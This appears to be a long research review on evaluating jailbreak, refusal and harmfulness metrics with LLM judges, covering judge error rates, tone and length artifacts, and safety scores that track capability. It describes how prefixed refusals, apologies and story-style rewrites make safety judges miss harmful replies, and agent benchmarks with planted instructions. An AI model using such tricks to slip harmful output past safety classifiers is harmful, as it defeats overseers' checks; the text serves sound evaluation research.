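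*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies and using them to correct the result. Rearranging the formula gives

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction gives 0.50 for both models in the example if the judge's error rates are estimated separately for each model. But if a researcher pooled the two models' replies to reduce labelling, the estimated TPR would be 0.83 and the FPR 0.23, giving corrected rates of 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The correction would then widen the false gap between the models from 14 points to 23.

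In some published results, changing the judge reverses which model has the higher jailbreak success rate, which uniform errors across models would not explain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while ChatGPT as the judge gave 64 and 36 percent. Either the judges applied different definitions of success or at least one of them made different errors on the two models.

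Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, compared their own evaluator with the one from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. For one attack on 100 requests, the results were:

| What counts as success | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench's verdict | 93% | 78% |
| Partial or full success according to JADES | 69% | 72% |
| Full success according to JADES | 14% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly easier to jailbreak according to JailbreakBench's verdicts, but under either JADES rule the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The drop from about 70 percent to 10 or 14 percent comes entirely from the definition of success, since the evaluator is the same in both rows.

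*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured judges' errors separately for each target model. It used sets of replies in which people had rated half the replies harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On replies to plain harmful requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 percent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for Gemma 27B. The figures are low partly because people labelled only replies that another classifier had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Because they describe difficult cases, they cannot be used in the formula for an ordinary set of replies.

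### Six evaluators and their definitions

Some apparent judge errors are disagreements about what counts as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares the criteria built into six common evaluators.

| Evaluator | A reply counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | a trained classifier recognises the specified harmful behaviour in it |
| JailbreakBench | a language model gives it a single overall verdict of success, using a fixed rubric |
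| JailbreakRadar | it adds something to the prompt, stays relevant, and gives some of the requested information or expresses willingness to |
| StrongREJECT | it is not a refusal, and is convincing and specific enough |
| JADES | it answers enough of the sub-questions into which the evaluator divides the request |
| JailMeter | its relevant parts match the harmful intent and form a sufficiently complete answer |

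StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to any reply that its judge classes as a refusal, so the score depends on refusal by definition. The judge rates other replies on how convincing and specific they are, and the evaluator combines these ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A model that calls a fraudulent email unethical and then writes it could therefore score zero or quite high, depending on whether the judge classes the reply as a refusal.

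JADES gives each sub-question a weight and scores each answer from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues describe a reply to a request for bomb-making instructions that listed baking ingredients and gave only vague assembly steps. The reply scored 0 on materials (weight 0.35), 0.25 on assembly (weight 0.45) and 0 on detonation (weight 0.20). The weighted total is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.1125, below the cut-off of 0.25, so JADES counts the attack as a failure. JailbreakRadar would probably count it as a success, because the reply is relevant and the model seems willing to help.

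Either verdict can be correct, depending on what the test is for. A developer who wants its model to decline such requests has reason to count the baking reply as a training failure, while a researcher measuring how much dangerous information the attack produced should count it as harmless.

### Judges that disagree across criteria and harms

The choice of judge also matters more for some criteria and kinds of harm than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six language-model judges that each answered six yes-or-no questions about the same replies. Of the English replies, 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1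 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Question about the reply | Advice and decisions: same label | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: same label | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |

The agreement percentages alone would be misleading. The target model almost never refused to give advice, so the judges could agree on nearly every reply by answering "no" when asked whether it was a refusal. If two judges each label 2 of 100 replies as refusals but never the same one, they still agree on 96 replies, which is no better than chance.

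The six judges agreed no better than chance on whether advice was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by labelling most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Its safety labels for the same replies in six languages were moderately consistent (alpha = 0.58), which suggests that it applied a different standard rather than labelling at random. The study has no human labels to show which judge was right, and there may be no right answer until someone defines safe advice. Averaging the judges' labels would mix their definitions without showing which one to use.

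The study is also limited because GPT-4o mini both wrote all the replies and served as one of the judges, where it gave every piece of advice the same safety label. With replies from only one model, the study cannot show whether the judges' disagreements would change a ranking of target models.

### What agreement with human labels can establish

The six-evaluator study compared the evaluators with human labels from two datasets that define success differently. Chu and colleagues made JailbreakQR, which has 400 replies that annotators labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. For a two-way comparison, partial success counts as success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the other dataset, JailMeter-Eva, in *JailMeter*. They labelled 330 replies that contained no explicit refusal, and counted only complete, clear and relevant answers as successes.

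The success rate depends heavily on whether partial answers count. Annotators labelled 117 of the JailbreakQR replies successful and 138 partially successful. The success rate based on these labels is 29 percent if only the fully successful replies count and 64 percent if partial answers are included.

JADES matched human labels most often on both datasets, agreeing with 92.3 percent on JailbreakQR and 95.2 percent on JailMeter-Eva. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate and is 100 percent for a perfect judge, was 92.5 percent on JailbreakQR and 89.3 percent on JailMeter-Eva, compared with 81.2 and 69.6 percent for JailbreakBench.

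F1 is more useful than accuracy for JailMeter-Eva because only 73 of its 330 replies are successes. A judge that labelled every reply a failure would be 77.9 percent accurate, and one evaluator that Huang and colleagues tested had exactly that accuracy and found no successes. JailbreakBench's accuracy is not much higher, at 85.5 percent. Its published percentages correspond to finding 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagging 30 failures. Its labels would give a success rate of 26 percent, close to the human rate of 22 percent, although 48 of them are wrong. On a model with a different true rate, the missed successes and wrongly flagged failures might not offset each other as well.

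The JADES team made the JailbreakQR dataset, and the JailMeter team made JailMeter-Eva. Each evaluator may share assumptions with its own team's dataset about what counts as success, as the six-evaluator study acknowledges. JADES's result on JailMeter-Eva is therefore better evidence than its result on JailbreakQR, because a different team labelled the replies. The result is a little surprising, since JADES's cut-off counts some partial answers as successes and the labels do not, but perhaps few of the replies were partial.

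Another reason for caution about the JailbreakQR results is that the accuracy and F1 published for JADES imply at most about 223 successes in the dataset, while Chu and colleagues counted 255. The two studies may have used different versions of the data or the labels.

The results also depend on the language model inside the evaluator. JADES matched 98.5 percent of the JailbreakQR labels with GPT-4o in its developers' test, and 92.3 percent with a Qwen model in the six-evaluator study. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) found that JADES matched only 81.3 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, even though that test left out the partially successful replies. StrongREJECT's F1 on JailMeter-Eva was 37.5 percent with GPT-4o mini in Huang and colleagues' test and 85.0 percent with the Qwen model. Reports that an evaluator agrees with people should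 therefore name the model it used.

Neither dataset is enough to justify using a judge to compare target models. All the JailMeter-Eva replies come from GPT-4o mini, so the dataset cannot reveal judge errors that differ between models. JailbreakQR has replies from four models, but an overall agreement figure averages over them and could hide a difference like the one between models A and B. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack method.

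Wu and colleagues show that jailbreak success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. They count an attack as successful only if the reply contains correct instructions that someone could follow. They collected 154 replies from models that had deliberately given a wrong answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT labelled 95.5 percent of these as successes, although it had matched 92.0 percent of the human labels on the clear JailbreakQR cases. Wu and colleagues' own evaluator, which checks each step against web sources, labelled 42.2 percent as successes. They did not verify that every reply was wrong, so some of these success labels may be correct even by their definition.

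The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a different rule, counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not work. StrongREJECT may have been right about most of the 154 replies under that rule, but it was wrong about nearly all of them under Wu and colleagues' rule, assuming the replies were as inaccurate as intended.

An evaluator that agrees closely with human labels can therefore replace annotators for similar replies, as long as the judge model stays the same and the definition of a successful jailbreak suits the purpose. A developer checking whether its model tries to comply with harmful requests could use labels like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Someone estimating how much harmful advice that works an attack produces would need labels from people who can check the advice, and could not rely on a judge's agreement with labels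 that count any attempt to comply.

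## Tone and length as shared artifacts

If a judge treats an apology as a sign of safety, a target model that apologises often will look safer than it is on every metric that uses the judge. Its scores for refusal, jailbreak resistance and harmlessness will all rise, and across a panel of models these scores will correlate more strongly than the properties they are named after. A *shared artifact* is a feature that is irrelevant to the constructs but moves several scores together.

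Tone and reply length are two likely shared artifacts. Researchers usually study tone by experiment, changing how a reply sounds and having the judge rate it again. They more often adjust for length statistically, which gives weaker evidence, since a reply may be long because it contains more harmful detail.

### When an artifact makes scores correlate

Suppose two scores change by *b*₁ and *b*₂ points when a stylistic feature goes from absent in a model's replies to present in all of them. If the feature is unrelated to both constructs, it adds

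*b*₁ × *b*₂ × Var(feature)

to the covariance of the two scores, which is their correlation before division by their standard deviations. Var(feature) is the variance across target models in how often they use the feature. The product is zero if either judge ignores the feature, and also if every model uses it equally often. An artifact therefore needs judges that respond to it and models that differ in it. A bias that affects all models equally shifts the average score but leaves the correlation alone.

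Suppose one judge scores models on both refusing plain harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, and it marks a fifth of harmful replies as safe when they open with an apology. If models give harmful replies to about half the prompts in each test, a model that always apologises scores about 10 points higher on both tests than one that never does. If the share of harmful replies with an apology has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across the models tested, this artifact adds variation with a standard deviation of 3 points to each score. If the two properties are unrelated and each also has a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores correlate at 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50. If instead every model apologises in half of its harmful replies, all the scores are about 5 points too high, but the correlation is 0.

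The same bias matters less when the models' true scores differ more. If their standard deviation is 10 points instead of 3, the bias creates a correlation of only 9/(100 + 9), or about 0.08.

An artifact can also create a negative correlation. For instance, a judge that counts hedged replies as refusals would exaggerate the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

### Apologies in paired comparisons

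In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language-model judges on 2,303 pairs of replies to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse material. The judges picked the safer reply in each pair or declared a tie. The team tested five artifacts: an apology at the start, a made-up authority, a closing offer of further help, a longer wording with the same meaning, and the order of the two replies.

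In the first of two tests, the judge compared each reply with a copy that contained the artifact, so the right answer was always a tie. In the second, the judge compared replies from two different models, and the team measured how much a model's win rate changed when all of its replies contained the artifact. The ranges below cover all 11 judges, and a positive number means the judge favoured the artifact (or, for order, the reply shown first).

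| Artifact | Near-identical replies: net preference (%) | Replies from two models: change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to 97 | −8 to 15 |
| Made-up authority | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |
| Longer wording | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
| Order of replies | −36 to 64 | −29 to 18 |

The paper's headline figure, that apologies can sway preferences by up to 98 percent, is GPT-4 Turbo's result on near-identical replies (97 in the paper's table). That test exaggerates the practical effect because the two replies differ only in the apology, so even a judge that gives apologies very little weight could choose the apologetic one every time. When the replies came from different models, other differences decided most comparisons, and the same judge's win rates changed by 15 points.

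Fifteen points is still a large change, but it comes from an extreme case in which one model always apologises and the other has no added apologies. If the effect is proportional, the gap between the scores of two models whose apology rates differ by 30 percentage points would change by about 4.5 points. Command R, a judge that penalised apologies, would shift the gap in the opposite direction. The artifact would therefore weaken the correlation between scores from judges with opposite biases.

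The order in which replies were shown changed win rates the most, but it is unlikely to be a shared artifact. Order is not a property of a model, and a researcher can remove its effect by showing each pair in both orders.

Judges that agreed more often with people were not less affected by the artifacts. The judges matched human preferences in 62 to 71 percent of cases. Command R Plus was among the lowest, at 62 percent, yet apologies barely affected it. GPT-4 Turbo, the most sensitive judge, reached 67 percent. In the published figures for all 11 judges, agreement with people correlated at about 0.5 with the size of the apology effect on near-identical replies, and at about 0.1 with the effect on win rates. Both correlations would be negative if agreement protected against the artifact, although 11 judges are too few for a precise estimate.

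Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how a judge's verdicts can match people's for the wrong reason. If most of the safe replies in a labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will score well on it. Its accuracy will fall on safe replies that don't apologize and unsafe replies that do.

They also tried majority votes among several judges. The best jury combined three judges that had done well individually or had opposite biases. It was more robust than most single judges, but apologies and reply order still affected it.

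### Adding text to an unchanged reply

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that label one reply at a time, as most safety metrics do. The study added fixed text before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from four target models, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. Six additions made harmful replies sound safer, and three made refusals sound more dangerous. Eight judges rated every version. They included a keyword rule, general chat models and two *guard models*, which are built to filter harmful content.

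The main measure is the flip rate, the share of replies correctly labelled in their original form whose label changed after the addition. Judges can also change their labels when a reply stays the same, so the team had them rate the original replies three times and counted how often the three labels were not all the same. For Llama Guard 4, the team could repeat only some of the altered replies.

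Additions to a reply can be *tone-only* or *claim-adding*. Tone-only additions, such as a disclaimer or some moralising, make no new claim. Claim-adding ones assert something, for instance that the model declines the request or that the material has a legitimate purpose, and this may be relevant to what the judge is supposed to measure. Some definitions of refusal include replies that decline and then comply, so a judge of refusal that changes its label after such an addition may be applying its definition correctly. A judge of harmful content that changes its label is making a mistake, because the harmful content is still there. Only tone-only additions are clearly irrelevant to both refusal and harmfulness.

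| Judge | Refusal placed before a harmful reply (%) | Claim of a legitimate purpose (%) | Largest tone-only effect (%) | Disagreement on repeat runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general prompt | 19.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only prompt | 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
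| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Placing a short refusal before an unchanged harmful reply had the largest effect among these judges, flipping 58 of GPT-4o mini's 291 correct labels (19.9 percent). Chance variation between runs explains little of this, since taking the majority of three ratings lowered the rate only to 18.2 percent. The same addition hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5, while Llama Guard 4 was more vulnerable to the claim of a legitimate purpose. DeepSeek-Chat's flips are uninformative because its labels changed between repeated runs more often than any addition changed them.

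Tone-only additions flipped an average of 2.1 percent of labels for GPT-4o mini, 1.7 percent for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6 percent for each of the other language-model judges. The strongest addition flipped 4.8 percent of GPT-4o mini's labels, but some of those flips corrected earlier mistakes, and the net effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Changing the judge's prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's flip rate from 19.9 percent to 1.7 percent. The original, general prompt already had instructions to judge content rather than tone, and to count a reply as unsafe if it refused and then complied. The new prompt was shorter, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only specific, usable harmful content. A researcher who finds that tone affects a score may therefore be able to fix the judge by changing its prompt rather than its model.

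The table leaves out the keyword rule, whose results are puzzling. The paper describes a rule that labels a reply safe if it contains a refusal phrase, yet placing a refusal before the harmful replies changed none of the rule's labels.

These flip rates can replace the one-fifth error rate in the invented panel where the true standard deviation is 3 points. If GPT-4o mini with its general prompt produces both scores, the added refusal creates a correlation of about 0.50, a typical tone-only addition creates one of about 0.01, and the strongest tone-only addition creates one of about 0.05. If Claude Haiku 4.5 produces one of the two scores, the added refusal creates a correlation of only about 0.01, because the formula multiplies the two judges' sensitivities. These figures depend on the invented spread of styles, but they suggest that tone alone is a weak shared artifact for these judges,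 while an insincere refusal can be a strong one when the same vulnerable judge produces both scores.

The two experiments gave consistent results on this. The apology that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added also said that the chatbot could not respond, so it added a claim in Zhou and colleagues' terms. The closing offer of help, which was closer to pure tone, changed win rates by at most 2 points.

The added refusal also changed the judge's labels much more for some models than for others. It flipped 39 percent of GPT-4o mini's correct labels for Vicuna 13B and 26 percent for Llama 2 7B, but 8 percent for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even if all four models used this opening equally often, Vicuna's score would benefit most. The condition that models differ in the feature is therefore slightly too narrow, because models may instead differ in how strongly the feature affects the judge's labels for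 their replies.

Neither experiment shows how much tone contributes to published correlations. Zhou and colleagues used only four target models, all two generations old, and nearly every language-model judge labelled the models' harmful replies unsafe. The additions reordered the models, but the team could not distinguish the changes from sampling error. Neither study measured how often current models use such openings unprompted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to check, arguing that target models have distinct styles and that some may look robust because judges misread their style.

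### Rewriting the whole reply

A sentence of commentary may be too small a change to represent the differences between real models. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news or as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly.

The story style made three of the four safety judges miss more harmful replies. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies (12 percent) before the change in style and 18 (36 percent) after it. The share missed rose from 50 to 70 percent for ShieldGemma and from 2 to 12 percent for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did not miss more, and bullet points made little difference to any judge.

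These effects are much larger than those of tone-only additions, but a rewrite can change more than tone. A story that humans labelled "harmful" may still have left out a quantity or a step. Some of the judges may therefore have been responding to vaguer content, which would be correct for a judge that rates how usable the content is.

An agreeable tone can cause the opposite error. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language-model judges with written grading instructions tend to overrate the harm of replies that agree to help and then provide nothing. A model that often opens with enthusiasm could therefore look less safe on several metrics at once. *HarmBench* (2024) ran a related test of classifiers on three kinds of unusual reply, including replies that refuse at first and then comply. Many classifiers then in use were unreliable on these tests.

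### Adjusting a correlation for length

To remove the influence of length, a researcher can calculate a *partial correlation*. The researcher predicts each score from the models' average reply length, keeps the part that length does not predict, and correlates the two remainders. For scores *x* and *y* and length *z*, the result is

*r*(*xy* given *z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*)*r*(*yz*)) / √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²))

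Suppose the attack success rate and a harmfulness score correlate at 0.70 across models, and at 0.80 and 0.75 with reply length. Then

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.5625)) = 0.10/0.397 = 0.25

The partial correlation does not establish that most of the original agreement was an effect of length. Sampling error is one reason, though not the main one. With 30 independent models, the 95 percent interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.13 to 0.57, so the size of the remaining relation would be very uncertain.

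The same three correlations can arise without any length bias. Suppose models differ in how much harmful detail they provide, and this detail raises both scores and makes replies longer. If the attack success rate loads 0.86 on harmful detail, the harmfulness score 0.81 and length 0.93, the three correlations are again 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, even though the judges ignore length. Harmful detail then accounts for the whole correlation of 0.70 between the two scores, yet adjusting for length still lowers it to 0.25, because length closely tracks the harmful detail that both scores are meant to measure.

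The correlations alone cannot show whether length is a *confounder*, an outside influence on both scores, or a consequence of the construct. If it is a consequence, adjusting for length removes variation the researcher wanted to keep.

Some evaluators explicitly include detail in the construct. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more specific replies, and JADES gives higher scores to replies that cover more of the request. Specificity and coverage usually take more words, so adjusting either score for length would penalise thorough instructions.

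Refusals complicate this further because they tend to be short. Suppose refusals average 50 words and answers 400. A model that declines 90 percent of harmful requests will average 85 words per reply, while one that declines half will average 225, even though the two models write equally long answers. The difference in average length then comes entirely from how often each model refuses, so adjusting for length would remove the refusal rate from both scores.

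Length may also correlate with other traits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had described a conflict online and whom other users had judged at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were 73 to 125 characters shorter on average, depending on the statistical model. Adjusting for length could therefore also change a sycophancy score.

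A better adjustment would use the length of each model's replies to ordinary harmless questions. This measures a model's general tendency to write at length without counting refusals or harmful detail. It is still imperfect because more capable models may write longer replies to every kind of question and also give more useful harmful answers.

### What longer replies do to judges

Length appears to affect judges less in experiments than the invented correlations might suggest. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a language model reword replies at greater length without adding information. No judge's win rates moved by more than about 2 points, and on near-identical replies most judges slightly preferred the shorter version. Earlier studies found a preference for longer replies, but those replies may also have been better. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, Command R both wrote the longer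 versions and served as a judge, so its results as a judge may reflect a preference for its own wording.

The effect of extra length depends on what the added text contains, so a single coefficient for length averages over different effects. Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to harmful replies and found that some judges then missed far more of them. HarmBench's classifier missed more as the added text became longer. Restating the same content had little effect in the earlier experiment, whereas harmless additions can make a reply look safer and extra harmful detail should make it look worse.

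*HarmBench* (2024) varied how many tokens the target models could generate and scored the replies by searching for set phrases, as earlier studies had done. The choice of limit changed attack success rates by up to 30 percent, so results from papers with different limits were not comparable. *HarmBench* then fixed the limit at 512 tokens and trained a classifier that was less sensitive to it.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that measured success fell as replies became longer. Adding text to the end of a harmful reply should not normally make it harmless, so they suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. A judge that searches for refusal phrases could easily make more errors on longer replies. If a refusal phrase has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the search will miss 5 percent of 100-token harmful answers and about 23 percent of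 500-token ones.

A common token limit makes studies easier to compare, but reply length can still differ between models and act as a shared artifact. One model may stop after 100 tokens while another reaches the limit every time. The limit may also cut off the harmful part of a long answer. About 60 percent of the replies that Zhou and colleagues used stopped mid-sentence because of the limit, although the cut was the same in the original and altered versions.

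Newer studies mostly find that longer replies have an advantage, but its size depends on the task and the grading procedure. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that longer replies usually scored higher on both of its measures of harmful capability, and warns that length alone could skew a comparison. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), redundant text swayed general-purpose judges much more under some grading procedures than others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided six datasets by output length and did not find that judges generally become less accurate on longer text.

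A preference for longer replies is not necessarily a mistake. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, language-model judges favoured longer replies by 17.3 percent, and people favoured them by 12.9 percent. People may share the bias, or the longer replies may have been better.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is correct. A judge that chooses the longer answer exactly when it is correct has no bias by this measure. A safety researcher could apply the same subtraction to pairs in which people have marked the more harmful reply. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses a simpler check. It compares reply lengths across safety outcomes, using both automatic verdicts and parents' labels. This comparison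 can reveal an association between length and safety outcomes, but not whether the judge caused it.

### Length-controlled scoring

Some benchmarks of general quality build an adjustment for length into the score. In AlpacaEval, a language model acts as the judge, choosing between a target model's reply and a baseline reply. Developers could raise their models' win rates by making replies longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the target model, the instruction and the difference in length. It then estimates the win rate the model would have if both replies were equally long.

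The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, but it did not remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) asked one model for replies of different lengths and found that the model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23 to 29 percent. Asking for a shorter reply may also change its quality, so this variation doesn't prove that the correction failed.

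The same method would be harder to apply to safety scores. The regression would predict each unsafe verdict from the target model, the prompt and the reply's length, then compare models at a common length. But one model may decline nearly every request in one sentence while another writes pages of instructions. If no replies from the two models have similar lengths, the comparison depends entirely on the shape of the regression curve.

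### Varying tone and length separately

An experiment could avoid these problems by changing tone and length while keeping the content fixed, then recalculating the correlations between scores. No published study appears to have done this for jailbreak, refusal and harmfulness scores together. Khan and Hadfield-Menell came closest by crossing prompt sets with scorers, but their constructs were categories of harm and they did not vary tone or length.

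*MME-Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.97 between the refusal rate and the rate of harmful replies across 17 models that handle both images and text. The paper credits refusal with preventing harmful output, which is plausible because a model that declines usually gives no harmful content. The correlation could also partly come from the scoring rules, or from judges that react to the same style in both measurements.

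A suitable experiment would have five steps:

1. Collect replies from at least 30 target models to plain harmful requests and to the same requests inside jailbreak attacks. Score refusal on the plain requests, attack success on the attacks, and harmfulness only on replies that give an answer.
2. Rewrite every reply in a plain and an apologetic tone, each at a shorter and a longer length. Set one pair of lengths for refusals and another for answers, so that the difference between declining and answering remains. Reach the longer versions by restating content, and set the shorter length high enough that no harmful detail has to go.
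3. Check that the content has not changed.
4. Have each metric's own judge rate the original and all four rewritten versions, more than once.
5. Calculate the correlations across models for the original replies, then for panels in which every model has the same tone, the same length, or both.

The third step needs the most care. *D-Judge* (2026) built pairs of replies with the same meaning but different harmfulness ratings, and used a language model to check that each version implied the other. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six graduate students compare 500 original and rewritten answers on criteria including factual consistency, logic and completeness. A safety study would need both automated and human checks, with people who can tell whether a rewrite has lost a step or a quantity. The model that rewrites the replies should not also judge them.

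Invented results show how to read the last step:

| Replies in the panel | Correlation between refusal and jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|
| As the models wrote them | 0.70 |
| Same tone | 0.55 |
| Same length | 0.68 |
| Same tone and length | 0.53 |

Tone accounts for much more of the agreement here than length does. The remaining 0.53 could reflect a real relation between the constructs or another shared method, such as the scoring format. If all four correlations were close to 0.70, tone and length could not explain the agreement, even if they correlated strongly with the scores.

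A drop in the correlation could also come from noise. When Zhou and colleagues added the refusal to harmful replies, GPT-4o mini's inconsistency across repeated judgments rose from 0.5 to 10 percent. The researcher would therefore need to use the repeat ratings from step four to correct for unreliability in each version separately.

Because the judges rate every version, the researcher can also mix versions without collecting more ratings. For example, one panel could combine apologetic replies from a random half of the models with plain replies from the rest. Repeating the random split many times would show how much correlation between the scores comes from differences in apology alone.

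One round of ratings with 300 prompts, 30 models, five versions and three judges would require 135,000 verdicts. Zhou and colleagues obtained more than 23,000 verdicts from commercial services for under $10, so a round at similar prices would cost about $60. Most of the expense would be paying people to check the rewritten replies.

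## Links to general capability and to behaviour outside the test

Even if refusal and jailbreak scores still agree after an experiment has held tone and length fixed, both might mostly measure *general capability*, the knowledge and reasoning skill that help a model with almost any task. They might also describe only how models behave during testing. Adding more safety tests to the comparison cannot rule out either possibility, because the added tests may have the same fault. Researchers need a separate measure of capability, as well as data on behaviour that the tests did not score.

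### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Desai and colleagues have since found that several kinds of safety benchmark still agree slightly more with capability tests than with other safety tests.

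Wang and four coauthors looked for the same problem in benchmarks for agents. They tested up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What earns a high safety score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | Correct labels |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains planted instructions | Ignoring the planted instructions |
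| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated office with planted instructions | Ignoring the planted instructions |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful tasks that take several steps | Completing little of each task |

Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful correlation. To measure capability, the team averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

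How closely R-Judge follows capability depends on how one scores it. *Specificity* is the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records the model labels unsafe. R-Judge's official score is F1. Across 20 models, the same answers gave these correlations:

| R-Judge score | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
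| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Stronger models are better at spotting unsafe records but hardly better at recognising harmless ones. A researcher could therefore use F1 to argue that R-Judge is largely a capability test, or specificity to argue that it isn't. The low correlations between specificity and capability are not very reliable, though, because specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU among the first nine models.

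Weak models can also look safe because they fail. AgentHarm's score counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest GPQA score. Its safety score may reflect both refusal and incompetence, which AgentHarm's score combines.

InjecAgent has a similar problem with invalid replies. Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid reply on only 116 of 300 items. Its safety score is 74 percent if every invalid reply counts as safe and 12 percent if every invalid reply counts as a successful attack. OpenAI's o3-mini gave 300 valid replies and scores 87 percent under either rule. The share of valid replies correlated at 0.55 with capability, so a seemingly minor scoring rule lets capability affect the safety score. The official rule, which drops invalid replies, doesn't solve this, because it scores weak models on fewer and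 possibly easier items.

### A constant answer that beats five models

Another check asks what a metric would award to a model that gives the same answer every time. Suppose a share π of R-Judge's records are unsafe and a model labels all of them unsafe. It finds every unsafe record, so its true positive rate is 1. Only a share π of its "unsafe" labels are right, so its precision is π. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate) = 2π/(1 + π)

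R-Judge has 301 unsafe records out of 571, so the proportion of unsafe records, π, is 0.527 and the constant answer scores 0.690. Wang's team found that the constant answer beats five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, correctly labelled 97 percent of the safe records as safe but scored 0.702, only 0.012 above the constant answer.

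F1 rewards labelling every record unsafe because it gives no direct credit for clearing a harmless one. The score for this strategy rises with the share of unsafe records, and would be 0.95 if 90 percent were unsafe. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 regardless of the share.

A refusal score has an even simpler weakness, since a model that declines everything gets 100 percent. Checking whether benchmarks agree would never expose this, because every benchmark made up only of harmful requests would rank that model first, which would increase the agreement between them.

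### What 18 models can establish

An apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety in seven models vanished when 18 were tested. It would have meant that models that raise few false alarms also carry out more harmful tasks. When Wang's team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what unrelated scores would produce. The correlation of +0.02 across all 18 models is also uncertain, since leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39.

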